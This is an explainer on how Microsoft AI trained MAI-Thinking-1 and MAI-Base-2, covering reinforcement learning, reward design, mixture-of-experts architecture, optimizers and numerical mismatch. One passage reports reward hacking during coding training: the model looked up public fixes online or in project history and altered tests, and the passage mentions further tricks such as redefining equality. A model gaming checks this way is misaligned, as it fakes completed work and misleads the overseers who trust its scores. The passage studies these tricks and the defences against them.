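One of Microsoft AI's examples of how the model's reasoning changed is a problem from AIME 2024. It gives the function *f*(*x*) = (*x* − 18)(*x* − 72)(*x* − 98)(*x* − *k*)/*x* and asks for the sum of the three positive values of *k* for which the function reaches its minimum at exactly two positive values of *x*. An early version of the model guessed that those two points were 18 and 98, or 72 and 98, numbers taken straight from the formula. It got 40, 152 and 512 for *k* and answered 704. A later version derived four candidates for *k*, 8, 32, 200 and 512, and checked each one. For 512, one of the two points was negative, so the model dropped 512 and gave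 the correct answer, 240. The reward had covered only the final answer, and the model took up checking because answers that included checks were more often right.

### The climb on coding and tool use

The second specialist learned to carry out tasks in several steps. In a coding task, the model can run commands and edit files in a copy of a real software project. It receives the result of each action before choosing the next, and the system scores the whole sequence at the end. The final reward applies equally to every token the model wrote.

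Microsoft AI built these tasks from pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on the public site GitHub. A useful pull request fixes a known problem and comes with tests. Some tests should fail before the fix and pass after it, which shows that the fix solved the problem. Others should pass both times, which shows that the fix did not break anything else.

Microsoft AI started with 102 million pull requests and found 4.87 million that were small enough, included tests and had a linked description of the problem. An AI agent built a working copy of the project for 2.08 million of those. About 745,000 yielded usable tests, and 265,617 passed the final checks. Many of the descriptions were still poor. Some contained little more than "fix things", so a model would have had to guess what the tests required. Microsoft AI had an agent rewrite them.

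Microsoft AI also trained the model on more than 150 simulated business systems, such as travel booking and inventory management, where the model might have over 50 tools available for a single task. Microsoft AI used language models to generate about 130,000 of these tasks.

Tests that a computer can run seem like a reliable basis for rewards, but the model found ways to pass them without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking. Microsoft AI used a language model to look for suspicious behavior, and people reviewed what it flagged. They found three main kinds:

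- The model searched the internet for the original fix, which was public on GitHub. Microsoft AI cut off internet access or restricted it to what a task needed.
- The model looked for the fix in the project's own history, which the copy still contained. Deleting the history would have removed information a programmer can legitimately use, so Microsoft AI deleted only what came after the starting point of the task.
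- The model changed the tests. Microsoft AI now hides the tests that belong to the fix and restores any altered test files before scoring.

The third defense is incomplete because a model can leave the test files alone and instead alter the testing software, or redefine equality so that every comparison succeeds. Microsoft AI relies on continued monitoring for such cases. Longer training makes the problem more serious, because a trick that works once earns a reward, which makes the model more likely to use it again.

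Microsoft AI mixed science and mathematics questions into this reinforcement-learning run. These questions made training more stable and improved the model's coding and tool use. Practice with tools did not affect the model's performance in science and mathematics.

### The climb on helpfulness and safety

A simple program cannot check whether a reply is tactful or answers what the user meant. For the third specialist, Microsoft AI therefore used a reward model, a version of its own model trained to predict which replies people prefer. It also used AI judges with written instructions, and simple checks for requests like "use fewer than 10 words".

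When Microsoft AI combined these scores, it gave any reply that broke its safety policies the lowest possible reward, whatever the reply's other qualities. Adding the scores would have let good writing make up for dangerous content. In one audit, 87.8% of the replies that broke the policies still got at least 3 out of 5 from the reward model. In some other cases, Microsoft AI ranked the criteria, so that general quality counted only if all the replies in a group had followed the user's instructions equally well.

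The judges also penalized refusals of harmless requests. Microsoft AI treats such refusals as defects, just like help with harmful requests, because otherwise a model could earn a good safety score by refusing nearly everything.

The rewards for factual questions follow a similar idea. A confident correct answer earns the most, and a correct answer with too much hedging earns less. Declining to answer is neutral, so it scores better than a confident false answer, which gets the largest penalty.

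### Merging the specialists

Microsoft AI combined the three specialists by fine-tuning a single model on their answers. Science, mathematics and competitive programming supplied 56% of the examples but 89% of the tokens, because their answers are long. Helpfulness and safety supplied 33% of the examples and 2% of the tokens. Microsoft AI found that it needed to balance the number of examples, and that the small share of tokens did not harm the third specialist's skills.

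A short final round of training improved the merged model's safety and style and reduced unnecessary refusals. Microsoft AI kept some science and coding questions in this round because without them the model slowly got worse at hard problems.

In *Reading notes on*, a commentary on the technical report, jianyuh (2026) gives interference between unlike tasks as the reason for training separate specialists. That may be true of style and safety, but in Microsoft AI's own results for science and coding, one helped the other and neither did harm. On Substack, kenhuangus raised the concern that merging loses some of each specialist's strength. Microsoft AI's main benchmark tables compare the merged model with its rivals but leave out the specialists, so they don't show how much it lost.

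### Results in June 2026

Microsoft AI most emphasized two scores: 97.0% on AIME 2025 and 52.8% on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks that is harder than SWE-Bench Verified. The table shows them with other results from Microsoft AI's report. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of tasks done by typing commands. Kimi K2.6 is a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All scores are percentages, and a dash means the report gives no score.

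| Test | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 97.0 | 95.6 | 99.8 | – | – |
| AIME 2026 | 94.5 | – | – | – | 96.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 84.2 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 92.8 | 90.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 73.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 | – | 80.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 52.8 | – | 53.4 | 57.7 | 58.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 46.0 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 75.1 | 66.7 |

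MAI-Thinking-1 was strong in mathematics and close to Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, but it was clearly behind in science and on Terminal-Bench. Microsoft AI had not trained it on tasks like those in Terminal-Bench. Rival developers reported their own models' scores and may have run the tests differently, and *Microsoft strikes out on its own* noted that no independent evaluations had yet appeared.

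Microsoft AI also paid for a blind comparison on 1,276 everyday tasks. Raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 49% of cases and Sonnet in 45%, with the rest tied. The average preference was 0.07 on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, a very small lead that just exceeded the 0.06 margin of error. Raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1's concision and style to Sonnet's but found no clear difference in accuracy. MAI-Thinking-1 lost to Claude Opus 4.6 by 52% to 43%.

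These results were good for a first reasoning model. They also show that a company can get close to the leading models without copying another laboratory's reasoning, which was the main point Microsoft AI wanted to make.

### "Learned, not inherited"

Microsoft AI's first design principle is that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited". The company concedes that distillation is faster, but argues that a model that acquires its skills by imitation is harder to steer and not robust enough for sustained improvement. It also argues that developers who cannot account for what shaped a model cannot fully understand its behavior or reliably improve it.

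The argument about control is the stronger of the two. If a model starts to reason strangely, its developer can look for the cause in the questions, the rewards and the earlier versions of the model. If the training data includes another company's answers, part of the cause may lie in a training process the developer has never seen. Starting from scratch also let Microsoft AI see clearly how reasoning develops, as in the AIME example.

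The claim about long climbs has less evidence behind it. A fair test would fine-tune one of two copies of MAI-Base-1 on another laboratory's reasoning and run the same climb on both, but Microsoft AI's report contains no such comparison. It does describe a series of climbs that continued successfully after the model was fine-tuned on answers from an earlier Microsoft model, so imitation itself did not stop the model from improving. Too much imitation did narrow the model's range, which gives Microsoft AI's worry some support, but the remedy was to limit fine-tuning to about a million varied answers.

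The same finding suggests how much extra work the principle required. If a million answers can pass on what a model learned over a long climb, a developer willing to use a stronger laboratory's answers could probably skip much of the early climbing. Microsoft AI had to do that climbing itself, which took computing and time and included runs that collapsed. In the process it learned how to run long climbs, which it would have needed to learn anyway to surpass any model it copied.

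Self-distillation also means that "learned" only loosely describes MAI-Thinking-1. The specialists discovered their skills through reinforcement learning, though with restarts. MAI-Thinking-1 got most of its reasoning by imitating them, then went through only light reinforcement learning of its own. The accurate claim is that the skills were learned within Microsoft.

Outside models still had minor roles. Microsoft AI used a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family to find near-duplicate documents in its pre-training data, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to grade answers on science and mathematics benchmarks. Neither taught MAI-Thinking-1 to reason. The AI judges that gave rewards during training and the language models that wrote some of the tasks matter more, but Microsoft AI does not say which models it used for most of this work. Despite a ban on distillation, a judge from another company would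 pass on some of that company's preferences through the rewards, even if MAI-Thinking-1 never trained on the judge's text.

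## August to October 2026: pre-training MAI-Base-2

Microsoft AI pre-trained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs over 38 days in August and September 2026. The training data contained about 50 trillion tokens, of which about 18%, or 9 trillion, related to images. The model has nearly three times as many parameters as MAI-Base-1, the base model behind MAI-Thinking-1. According to Le Monde Informatique, Microsoft had made its computing more efficient and used part of the gain to train a bigger model.

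| | MAI-Base-1 | MAI-Base-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 962 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | 34.7 billion | 80 billion |
| Active share | 3.6% | 2.9% |
| Training tokens | 30 trillion | about 50 trillion |
| Tokens per active parameter | about 865 | about 625 |
| Data | text and code | text, code and images |
| GPUs | about 8,000 GB200 | 16,000 GB200 |
| Layers with experts | every other layer | every layer |
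| Shared expert | no | yes |
| Optimizer | AdamW | Muon |
| Operations (rough estimate) | 6.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

The figures for MAI-Base-1 leave out another 3.55 trillion tokens of "mid-training". In that shorter stage, Microsoft AI gave more weight to science, mathematics and code, and increased the amount of text the model could handle at once to 256,000 tokens.

### MAI-Base-1

Each of MAI-Base-1's 78 layers has two parts. The first, attention, lets the model use earlier tokens when processing each token. In five out of six layers, attention covers only the last 512 tokens, which reduces the computation needed for long documents. In the sixth, it covers the whole text. The second part is a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. Layers alternate between a feed-forward network made up of the 512 experts and an ordinary "dense" network that every token passes through.

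The experts are on different GPUs, so the cluster has to send each token's data to the right GPUs and collect the results. The data for each token is a list of 6,656 numbers. Microsoft AI compresses the list to 3,072 numbers before sending it and expands it afterwards, which cuts the traffic by more than half.

Microsoft AI gathered the text from web pages, PDFs, public code on GitHub, books and journals, and tried to keep out anything written by AI. It also put a lot of work into removing repetition, because a large model can memorize a frequently repeated passage without learning much from it. Besides exact copies, which are easy to find, it removed families of pages built from one template, such as the near-identical pages of a calculator website. It also kept only a few of the many solutions that people have independently written to the same standard programming exercise.

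### The scaling ladder

Microsoft AI tests ideas on a scaling ladder, a series of models of increasing size built to the same plan, because testing every idea on a full-size model would take weeks on thousands of GPUs. In the MAI-Base-1 ladder, the number of layers determines everything else. For example, the length of the list of numbers representing each token is the number of layers times 256/3, which gives 1,024 for 12 layers and 6,656 for 78. The smallest model has 365 million active parameters and the largest has 35.6 billion.

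Every model in a comparison trains on the same number of tokens per active parameter, which is 100 to 200 for most architecture tests. Microsoft AI's full runs use 500 to 1,000, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to use afterwards.

The measure of success is the model's loss on text it has not trained on. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the loss for that token is −ln 0.5 = 0.69, and at a probability of 0.6 it is 0.51. The average loss over all the tokens in a test is the log-perplexity that Suleyman quoted in November.

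Microsoft AI fits a curve to the losses of the baseline ladder:

> *L* = *A* · *C*^(−α) + *E*

*C* is the amount of computation used in training, usually counted in arithmetic operations. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because some words can't be predicted with certainty, such as the name after "My sister's name is". *A* sets the size of the loss that training can remove, and α sets how fast that loss shrinks as *C* grows.

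Here is a made-up baseline with *A* = 1, α = 0.1 and *E* = 1, with *C* in units of 10²⁰ operations:

| Cost *C* | Loss *L* |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.794 |
| 100 | 1.631 |
| 1,000 | 1.501 |

Now a researcher trains a model with a new design at a cost of 100 and gets a loss of 1.600. To find out what that is worth, the researcher asks what the baseline would have to spend to reach 1.600. The equation 1.600 = *C*^(−0.1) + 1 gives *C* = (1/0.6)¹⁰ = 165. On a graph, this means starting at the new model's point, moving sideways at the same loss until meeting the baseline's curve, and reading off the cost there. The efficiency gain is the ratio of the two costs:

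> *EG* = *f*⁻¹(*L*′) ÷ *C*′ = 165 ÷ 100 = 1.65

*L*′ and *C*′ are the new model's loss and compute, and *f*⁻¹ gives the compute the baseline needs to reach a given loss. A gain of 1.65 means that the baseline would need 65% more compute to match the new model's loss.

The loss in this example fell by only 2%. Curves like this are so flat that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. A ladder can forecast the full-size model's loss before the run begins, but in this example an error of 0.01 in that forecast is equivalent to an error of about 17% in compute.

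Microsoft AI repeats the comparison at several sizes, because the benefit of a new idea often fades as models grow. A gain that falls from 1.6 to 1.4 to 1.2 as size increases may disappear at full size. Changes that still help at larger sizes become part of the next baseline, which later ideas have to improve on. Gains multiply when they do not overlap, so six changes with a gain of 1.4 each would together give a gain of 7.5.

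In one published example, going from 256 experts to 512, with 8 active in both cases, gave a gain of about 1.19, and going to 1,024 gave about 1.35. But extra experts make the model harder to run, and Microsoft AI chose 512 for MAI-Base-1. MAI-Base-2 is sparser, with 35 total parameters for each active one, compared with 28 in MAI-Base-1.

### Experts in every layer

Microsoft AI had already tested a model with experts in every layer when it designed MAI-Base-1, but decided against it. In tests on models of 12 to 30 layers, the best version of that layout had an efficiency gain of 1.03 over the alternating layout when measured in operations. Measured in training time on Microsoft AI's hardware, the gain was 0.82, meaning the alternating layout could reach the same loss in 82% of the time.

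GPUs run experts inefficiently because the work is uneven. If four GPUs hold one expert each and have 400 tokens to process, they all finish together when each expert gets 100 tokens. If one expert gets 160 and the others get 80 each, three GPUs sit idle until the fourth finishes, and the layer takes 60% longer. The GPUs also spend time passing tokens to one another.

For MAI-Base-2, Microsoft AI improved how its software manages memory and spreads work across experts. The share of the GPUs' computing capacity that the expert layers used rose from 24% to 35%, so the same arithmetic in those layers takes about 31% less time. That is more than the 18% by which the every-layer design had trailed in June. The comparison is loose because the expert layers account for only part of the training time and the alternating layout would have become faster too. But Le Monde Informatique also says the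 improvement is why Microsoft could put experts in every layer.

The shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the router's choices, was part of the same decision. In the June tests, the every-layer design without one had a gain of only 0.94 in operations. Replacing one of the 8 active experts with a shared one raised the gain to 1.03. In the alternating layout, shared experts made little or no difference, probably because the dense layers already handled the processing that all tokens need, such as basic grammar, which another component had to take over when Microsoft AI removed those layers.

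Other developers have ended up with a similar design. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes an open model from the research organization Open Athena that finished pre-training on 5 November. Marin also has experts in every layer and two shared experts, and it was trained with a version of the Muon optimizer.

Open Athena handled uneven loads by capping the number of tokens each of Marin's experts accepted and dropping the excess. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) reports that this dropped 3.4% of token-to-expert assignments. Dropping tokens makes training simpler and more regular, but Microsoft AI had moved away from it for MAI-Base-1 because it found that even a low rate could change which of two designs came out ahead in an experiment, which would have made the ladder less reliable.

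### Muon in place of AdamW

After each batch of data, the training software computes a gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change to each weight that would reduce the loss. An optimizer then uses the gradient to update the weights. AdamW, for years the usual choice for large models, treats each weight separately. It keeps running averages of the weight's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to give each weight a step of roughly standard size.

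Muon, which the researcher Keller Jordan introduced in 2024, treats a whole matrix of weights together. A small case shows the difference. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, so that it has four weights, and suppose the gradient is:

> 5.0  4.9
> 4.9  5.0

On its first step, AdamW would change all four weights by the same amount, because it divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's own size. This changes how the layer responds when both inputs rise together, but not how it responds to a difference between them, since for inputs of 1 and −1 the changes cancel out. The gap between 5.0 and 4.9 in the gradient is a weak signal about differences, but AdamW's step loses it. Muon would change the two diagonal weights equally and leave the other two alone, so the layer's response to the difference would change as much as its response to the sum.

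In general, Muon keeps a running average, *M*, of the gradient matrix, which can be factored as *M* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ. *U* and *V* hold the directions in which the matrix acts, and Σ holds the strength of each. Muon drops the strengths and uses *UV*ᵀ, which gives every direction the same weight. Factoring large matrices exactly would be slow, so Muon approximates *UV*ᵀ with a few matrix multiplications, which GPUs do well. As a result, the model can learn patterns whose gradients are weak, perhaps because they are rare in the data, before it has finished learning the common ones.

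Microsoft AI adopted Muon to make training more stable and efficient, but Muon requires more communication between GPUs than AdamW. AdamW updates each weight independently, so when a large matrix is split across many GPUs, each GPU can update its own part. Muon needs the whole matrix to compute an update, so Microsoft had to adapt it in several ways to limit the traffic between GPUs.

Muon also saves some memory. Wojdyla counts 16 bytes per parameter for training with an Adam-type optimizer, 8 of them for the two running averages. At that rate, MAI-Base-2 would need about 45 terabytes before processing any tokens, enough to fill about 225 GPUs. Muon keeps one average instead of two, which would save up to 11 terabytes. In practice it saves less, because developers generally keep Adam for some parts of a model. Marin, for instance, uses Adam for the router and the table that turns tokens into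 lists of numbers.

The recipe for MAI-Base-2 also includes gradient clipping, which guards against the occasional batch that produces an enormous gradient. If the overall length of the gradient exceeds a limit, the software scales the whole gradient down to that limit. With a limit of 1, it would divide a gradient of length 20 by 20. Muon already standardizes the size of its steps, but an enormous gradient can still distort the running average of gradients that Muon uses to choose their direction. With a typical setting, 95% of the average carries over from one step to the next, so a batch still has 60% of its original influence ten steps later. Clipping reduces that influence by shrinking the gradient before it enters the average.

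### Images from the start

Microsoft AI's listed sources for MAI-Base-1 are text and code. MAI-Base-2 also trained on images, from the start of pre-training. Developers usually feed an image to a language model by cutting it into small squares and converting each square into a list of numbers, like the list that represents a word. Attention can then connect a square in a diagram with a sentence about it.

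Training on text and images together from the start takes more compute than training on text alone and adding images at the end, but it avoids the risk of losing language skills. Once the weights have adapted to text, changing them to handle images can weaken those skills. Mixing the two from the start also means that Microsoft AI will not have to add vision in the middle of reinforcement learning.

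Images take up tokens that could have been text, but MAI-Base-2 still had about 41 trillion non-image tokens, well above the 30 trillion in MAI-Base-1's main run.

### How much computing the run took

A standard rule of thumb puts the computing for a training run at 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of tokens. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and in about twice as many when the software works out the gradient. For MAI-Base-2 the estimate is:

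> 6 × 80 billion × 50 trillion = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations

That is nearly four times the estimate for MAI-Base-1. It averages about 457 trillion operations per second per GPU over 38 days on 16,000 GPUs.

Nvidia rates a GB200 GPU at about 2,500 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. By this estimate, the run achieved about 18% of that speed. If Microsoft AI did most of the arithmetic in an 8-bit format, which has twice the rated speed, the share would be about 9%.

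Both figures are consistent with the 35% that Microsoft reported, which covers only the expert layers. The estimate spreads the work over all 38 days, including any time the cluster spent on communication, saving copies of the model or recovering from faults. The rule of thumb also leaves out part of the attention computation, so the true speed was probably somewhat higher. Large models with many experts rarely come near a chip's rated speed. Wojdyla reports 21.5% for Marin, a much smaller model on similar Nvidia hardware.

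### The efficiency results

On 15 October Microsoft AI reported that MAI-Base-2 needed between 4.2 and 12.3 times less computing, depending on the test, to reach a level comparable to that of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the base model of a 1.6-trillion-parameter system whose weights anyone can download. The company reported an improvement of between 6.3 and 12.7 times over MAI-Base-1. It also said that MAI-Base-2 did better on its held-out tests than every open-weight model it had tried, including models from Kimi, Qwen and MiMo.

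Suleyman told staff the same day that the new model needed a twelfth of DeepSeek's computing, iFeng (凤凰网) reported. That was the result on the most favorable test, and on the least favorable it was closer to a quarter.

The tests measure loss on text. The June report describes a collection of nearly 40 of them in five categories, and gives the weights that Microsoft AI uses to combine them:

| Category | Weight | Example of the test material |
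|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | Microsoft's private code |
| Science and engineering | 17.5% | solutions to graduate-level problems |
| Mathematics | 17.5% | solutions to advanced problems |
| General knowledge | 10% | hard trivia questions |
| Other languages | 5% | conversations with earlier models |

Microsoft AI prefers such tests to the more familiar question-and-answer tests because they take little compute and are less sensitive to formatting. A base model may have learned the answer to a multiple-choice question but not how to respond with a letter. One popular set of programming exercises mixes Windows and Unix line endings, which can be enough to make a base model fail.

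Models from different companies divide text into different tokens, so their losses per token can't be compared directly. One model might treat "hyperparameter" as a single token, for example, while another splits it into three. Developers can instead divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text, as the coding startup Magic did in its comparison with DeepSeek.

Microsoft used about three times as much computing for MAI-Base-2 as DeepSeek used for V4 Pro's base model, and got a better model, by a rough estimate based on Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). Magic matched DeepSeek's model with about 50 times less computing, an amount it puts at around half of what GPT-3 took. OpenAI's figure for GPT-3 was 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so DeepSeek's model took roughly 8 × 10²⁴. The efficiency figures mean that a model trained with Microsoft's recipe could have matched DeepSeek's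 after a much smaller run, which would have taken between one and three days on Microsoft's cluster.

Magic's result also makes the comparison look less exceptional. Its gains over DeepSeek's model were 48 times on private code, 45 times on research papers and 127 times on mathematical reasoning. Magic used its own tests and its largest run was many times smaller than Microsoft's, so nobody can rank the two recipes from these numbers. But they suggest that DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base is not hard to beat by a wide margin on tests the challenger has picked.

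By the time Microsoft published its comparison with DeepSeek V4 Pro, that was no longer DeepSeek's best model. On 10 September, 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026) reported an independent ranking in which a DeepSeek model about a third of the size had overtaken V4 Pro, at roughly a quarter of the cost per token. The ranking compares models after post-training, so it does not prove that the newer one has the better base model.

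The improvement over MAI-Base-1 is more informative because both models come from the same organization, which took the same general approach to collecting data and running tests. If the gain holds at full size, training a model as good as MAI-Base-2 with the older recipe would have taken between 1.5 × 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Even the lower figure would take eight months on the same 16,000 GPUs.

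Suleyman's comparison with OpenAI is the hardest to assess. He told staff that Microsoft had privately tested MAI-Base-2 against several OpenAI models, including "Spud", the model behind GPT-5.6, and had relied on technical information it holds about them. If MAI-Base-2 took a quarter as much computing as OpenAI's model, then OpenAI's model took about 10²⁶ operations. Microsoft's contract makes it plausible that Suleyman knows the true figure, but outsiders cannot check it.

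### A mixture tuned to the tests?

Elie Bakouch, a researcher who worked on Hugging Face's open SmolLM models, raised an objection that applies to all of Microsoft's own comparisons. Microsoft AI uses its tests to choose its training data. If it tuned the mixture to do well on the ladder's tests, some of the reported gain may come from that tuning and would not show up elsewhere.

The concern fits the method Microsoft AI described in June, which chooses the data mixture by minimizing a weighted loss on held-out tests. With half the weight on code, adding code to the mixture will tend to improve the combined score even if the model gets no better at anything else. DeepSeek chose its mixture for its own purposes and has never seen Microsoft's tests. Part of the factor of 4.2 to 12.3 could therefore reflect different priorities rather than a difference in how well the two companies train models.

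Microsoft AI responds to doubts about its tests by saying that the material is held out. Vendors wrote some of it to order, some comes from private Microsoft projects, and Microsoft AI removes anything similar from the training data. It had good reason to be strict, because it had seen data meant to improve coding also raise scores on obscure general knowledge, a sign that answers to public tests had leaked into the training set. Holding out the tests prevents the model from memorizing the answers, but it does not meet Bakouch's objection, because a developer can still tune a training mixture toward a test by adding more text of the same kind.

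There are some reasons to think tuning explains only part of the gain. The lowest figure on any test is still 4.2 for DeepSeek and 6.3 for MAI-Base-1, and a mixture that favored one subject would usually make the model weaker in others. Microsoft AI had also tuned MAI-Base-1's mixture to similar tests, so much of the effect should cancel out when the two MAI models are compared. Several of the changes, such as Muon and the shared expert, are unrelated to the choice of data.

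The best evidence is the log-perplexity of 0.819 that Suleyman reported for MAI-Base-2 on OpenAI's evaluation set. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that leading laboratories all report their log-perplexity, so that they could agree on limits not to cross until safety monitoring had caught up. Suleyman's figure was the first response, according to Faisal. Pre-training had ended two months earlier, so Microsoft AI is unlikely to have tuned its data to this set.

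On that test, MAI-Base-2 is far ahead of GPT-4, which scores about 0.91, and slightly behind OpenAI's newest models, which score below 0.8. This strong result confirms that the progress extends beyond Microsoft's own tests, but it gives less support to Suleyman's claim to staff in October that the model was better than OpenAI's. To better answer Bakouch's question, Microsoft could train two models on the same data, one with the old architecture and optimizer and one with the new, and publish how much of the gain remained.

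Microsoft AI is already preparing MAI-Base-3. Under the procedure it described in June, the changes that worked in MAI-Base-2 become the new baseline, so it will adopt an idea for the next model only if the idea improves on a baseline that already includes experts in every layer and Muon. Microsoft AI will also need to retest its data mixture, because it found with MAI-Base-1 that the best mixture for a small model is not always the best for a large one.

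## 2025 to November 2026: why small numerical differences damage long training runs

Microsoft AI said it built Rocket partly because of compounding "numerical mismatches", which had already made some of its MAI-Thinking-1 climbs collapse. Researchers elsewhere have studied the same problem since 2025. Their work explains the problem but does not describe Rocket's code, and most of their experiments used models far smaller than MAI-Base-2.

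The generating software and the learner each compute the probability of every token in a rollout, and their results often differ even when both use the same weights. Researchers call this training-inference mismatch, where "inference" means running a model to produce text.

In 2025 Yao, Liu and colleagues compared two popular open-source programs, vLLM for generating text and FSDP for training. With identical weights, the two could give significantly different probabilities for the same token. For certain tokens, vLLM computed a probability of 1 and FSDP computed a probability of 0.

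### Where the differences come from

Developers use separate programs for generation and learning because the generating software writes a rollout one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it, while the learner receives the finished rollout and can process all its tokens together. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch*, explain that the two programs therefore handle blocks of numbers with different shapes and may add the same numbers in a different order.

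The order matters because computers round after each addition. If a calculator keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The same thing happens in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. Adding 0.0078125 to 2 twice leaves 2 unchanged, while adding the two small numbers first gives 2.015625. A language model does billions of such additions for each token, and each layer works from the rounded results of the layer before.

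Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* pointed out that a model can answer the same question differently on different occasions, even when the same generating software always picks the most likely token. The lab fixed this by making each calculation "batch-invariant", so that the result for one request does not depend on how many others the GPU is processing at the time.

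Lower precision makes the rounding errors larger. Developers often generate rollouts in an 8-bit format for speed, while the learner works with 16 or 32 bits. Using more bits on only one side does not solve the problem. *Defeating the trainer-generator* describes a deliberately trivial test in which a model with 0.6 billion parameters earned rewards just for writing shorter answers. Training failed when the learner used 32 bits and the generating software used bfloat16. The same article reports that Qi and colleagues found in 2025 that switching to another 16-bit format, FP16, removed the mismatch. FP16 rounds eight times more finely than bfloat16 but covers a much narrower range of numbers.

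In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny rounding error can have a large effect because the router picks the experts with the highest scores. Suppose the model uses eight experts per token, and the eighth-best has a score of 0.1201 and the ninth-best 0.1200. An error of 0.0002 is enough to swap them, and the token then passes through a sub-network with entirely different weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason the mismatch between training and inference is more severe in these models.

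A swap can happen at many points. MAI-Base-1 has experts in 39 of its layers, so a 10,000-token answer involves 390,000 routing decisions. If rounding changed only one decision in 10,000, 39 decisions would still differ between the two programs. MAI-Base-2 has experts in every layer.

Some mismatches don't come from arithmetic. Microsoft AI had one in June, when its learner counted tokens that the generating software had excluded. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists another, which occurs when a system saves a rollout as text and later splits it into tokens again. The model may write "hyperparameter" as two tokens and the learner receive three. Saving the tokens themselves prevents this.

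### How a 1% error grows

The importance ratio measures the mismatch for a single token. It is the learner's probability divided by the probability that the generating software recorded. If the learner computes 0.500 and the recorded value is 0.495, the ratio is:

> 0.500 ÷ 0.495 = 1.0101

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the ratios multiply as well. If all 1,000 tokens of an answer had this error in the same direction, the ratio for the answer would be 1.0101¹⁰⁰⁰, and the learner would treat the answer as about 23,000 times more likely than it was when the model wrote it. If the errors were randomly up or down, most would cancel, and the ratio would typically stay between about 0.73 and 1.37.

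GRPO, the method Microsoft AI adapted for MAI-Thinking-1, uses each token's ratio separately, so a factor of 23,000 never enters an update. But this leaves part of the error uncorrected. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* points out that a token's ratio corrects for the choice of that token, but not for how likely the model was to reach that point in the answer.

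*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) attributes most of the instability to "drift", a consistent bias that builds up with every training step. Suppose the model is well on its way to a right answer and has to choose between two equally good tokens, A and B. Whichever it picks, the answer will probably earn a good score, so the learner will make that token more probable. If the learner gives each token a probability of 50% and the rollouts contain them equally often, these increases cancel out. But if rounding leads the generating software to pick A 51% of the time, the learner will gradually come to favor A.

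Sending the new weights to the generating software doesn't fix this, because the software makes the same rounding errors with them and again picks A slightly more often than the learner's calculated probability implies. Over 10,000 updates, a constant bias adds up to 10,000 times its original effect, whereas random errors of the same size would typically add up to only about 100 times, the square root of 10,000. A mismatch that does no visible harm in a short experiment can therefore ruin a training run that lasts for weeks.

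Researchers disagree about whether the mismatch itself also grows. Li and colleagues found that the numerical part stayed roughly constant during training. *Beyond Precision* (2026) concluded instead that mismatch gets worse as the model changes and the updates become noisier. It found that a sudden increase in answer length was an early sign of trouble, and it proposes reducing the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, when this happens.

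Li and colleagues' runs lasted only 40 steps, too few to rule out slow growth. Microsoft AI's experience fits better with *Beyond Precision*, since the mismatch tended to be larger once its model's answers had grown long and begun to mix languages. Both effects could occur in a long run, with a constant bias accumulating while the model gradually shifts toward outputs on which the two programs disagree more.

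### Policy lag

The learner's probabilities can also differ from the recorded ones because the weights have changed. This effect, called policy lag, would occur even if both programs did perfect arithmetic.

In synchronous training, the system generates a batch of rollouts, updates the weights, and then generates the next batch with the new weights. This avoids lag between batches but wastes a lot of computing capacity. According to Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model can take hours to generate one batch of 32,000-token rollouts, while the training GPUs sit idle.

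Asynchronous training generates rollouts and learns from them at the same time. If generating a batch takes 60 minutes and learning from it takes 30, a synchronous system needs 90 minutes per batch, but an asynchronous one can finish a batch every 60. The drawback is that the learner trains on rollouts from older weights. If it has made 110 updates and receives a rollout generated after update 102, the policy lag is 8.

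One importance ratio can contain both kinds of error. Suppose the generating software recorded 0.495 for a token, and the learner would have computed 0.500 with the same weights. By the time the learner processes the rollout, its weights have changed and it computes 0.550. The ratio splits exactly into two factors:

> 0.550 ÷ 0.495 = (0.550 ÷ 0.500) × (0.500 ÷ 0.495) = 1.10 × 1.0101 = 1.111

The first factor is the effect of policy lag, and the second is the numerical mismatch. To separate them, the learner needs the middle number, 0.500, which it can compute only with the old weights. *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* describes how, when a system no longer has that number, the corrections for the two errors become entangled, and a limit meant for one starts to affect the other.

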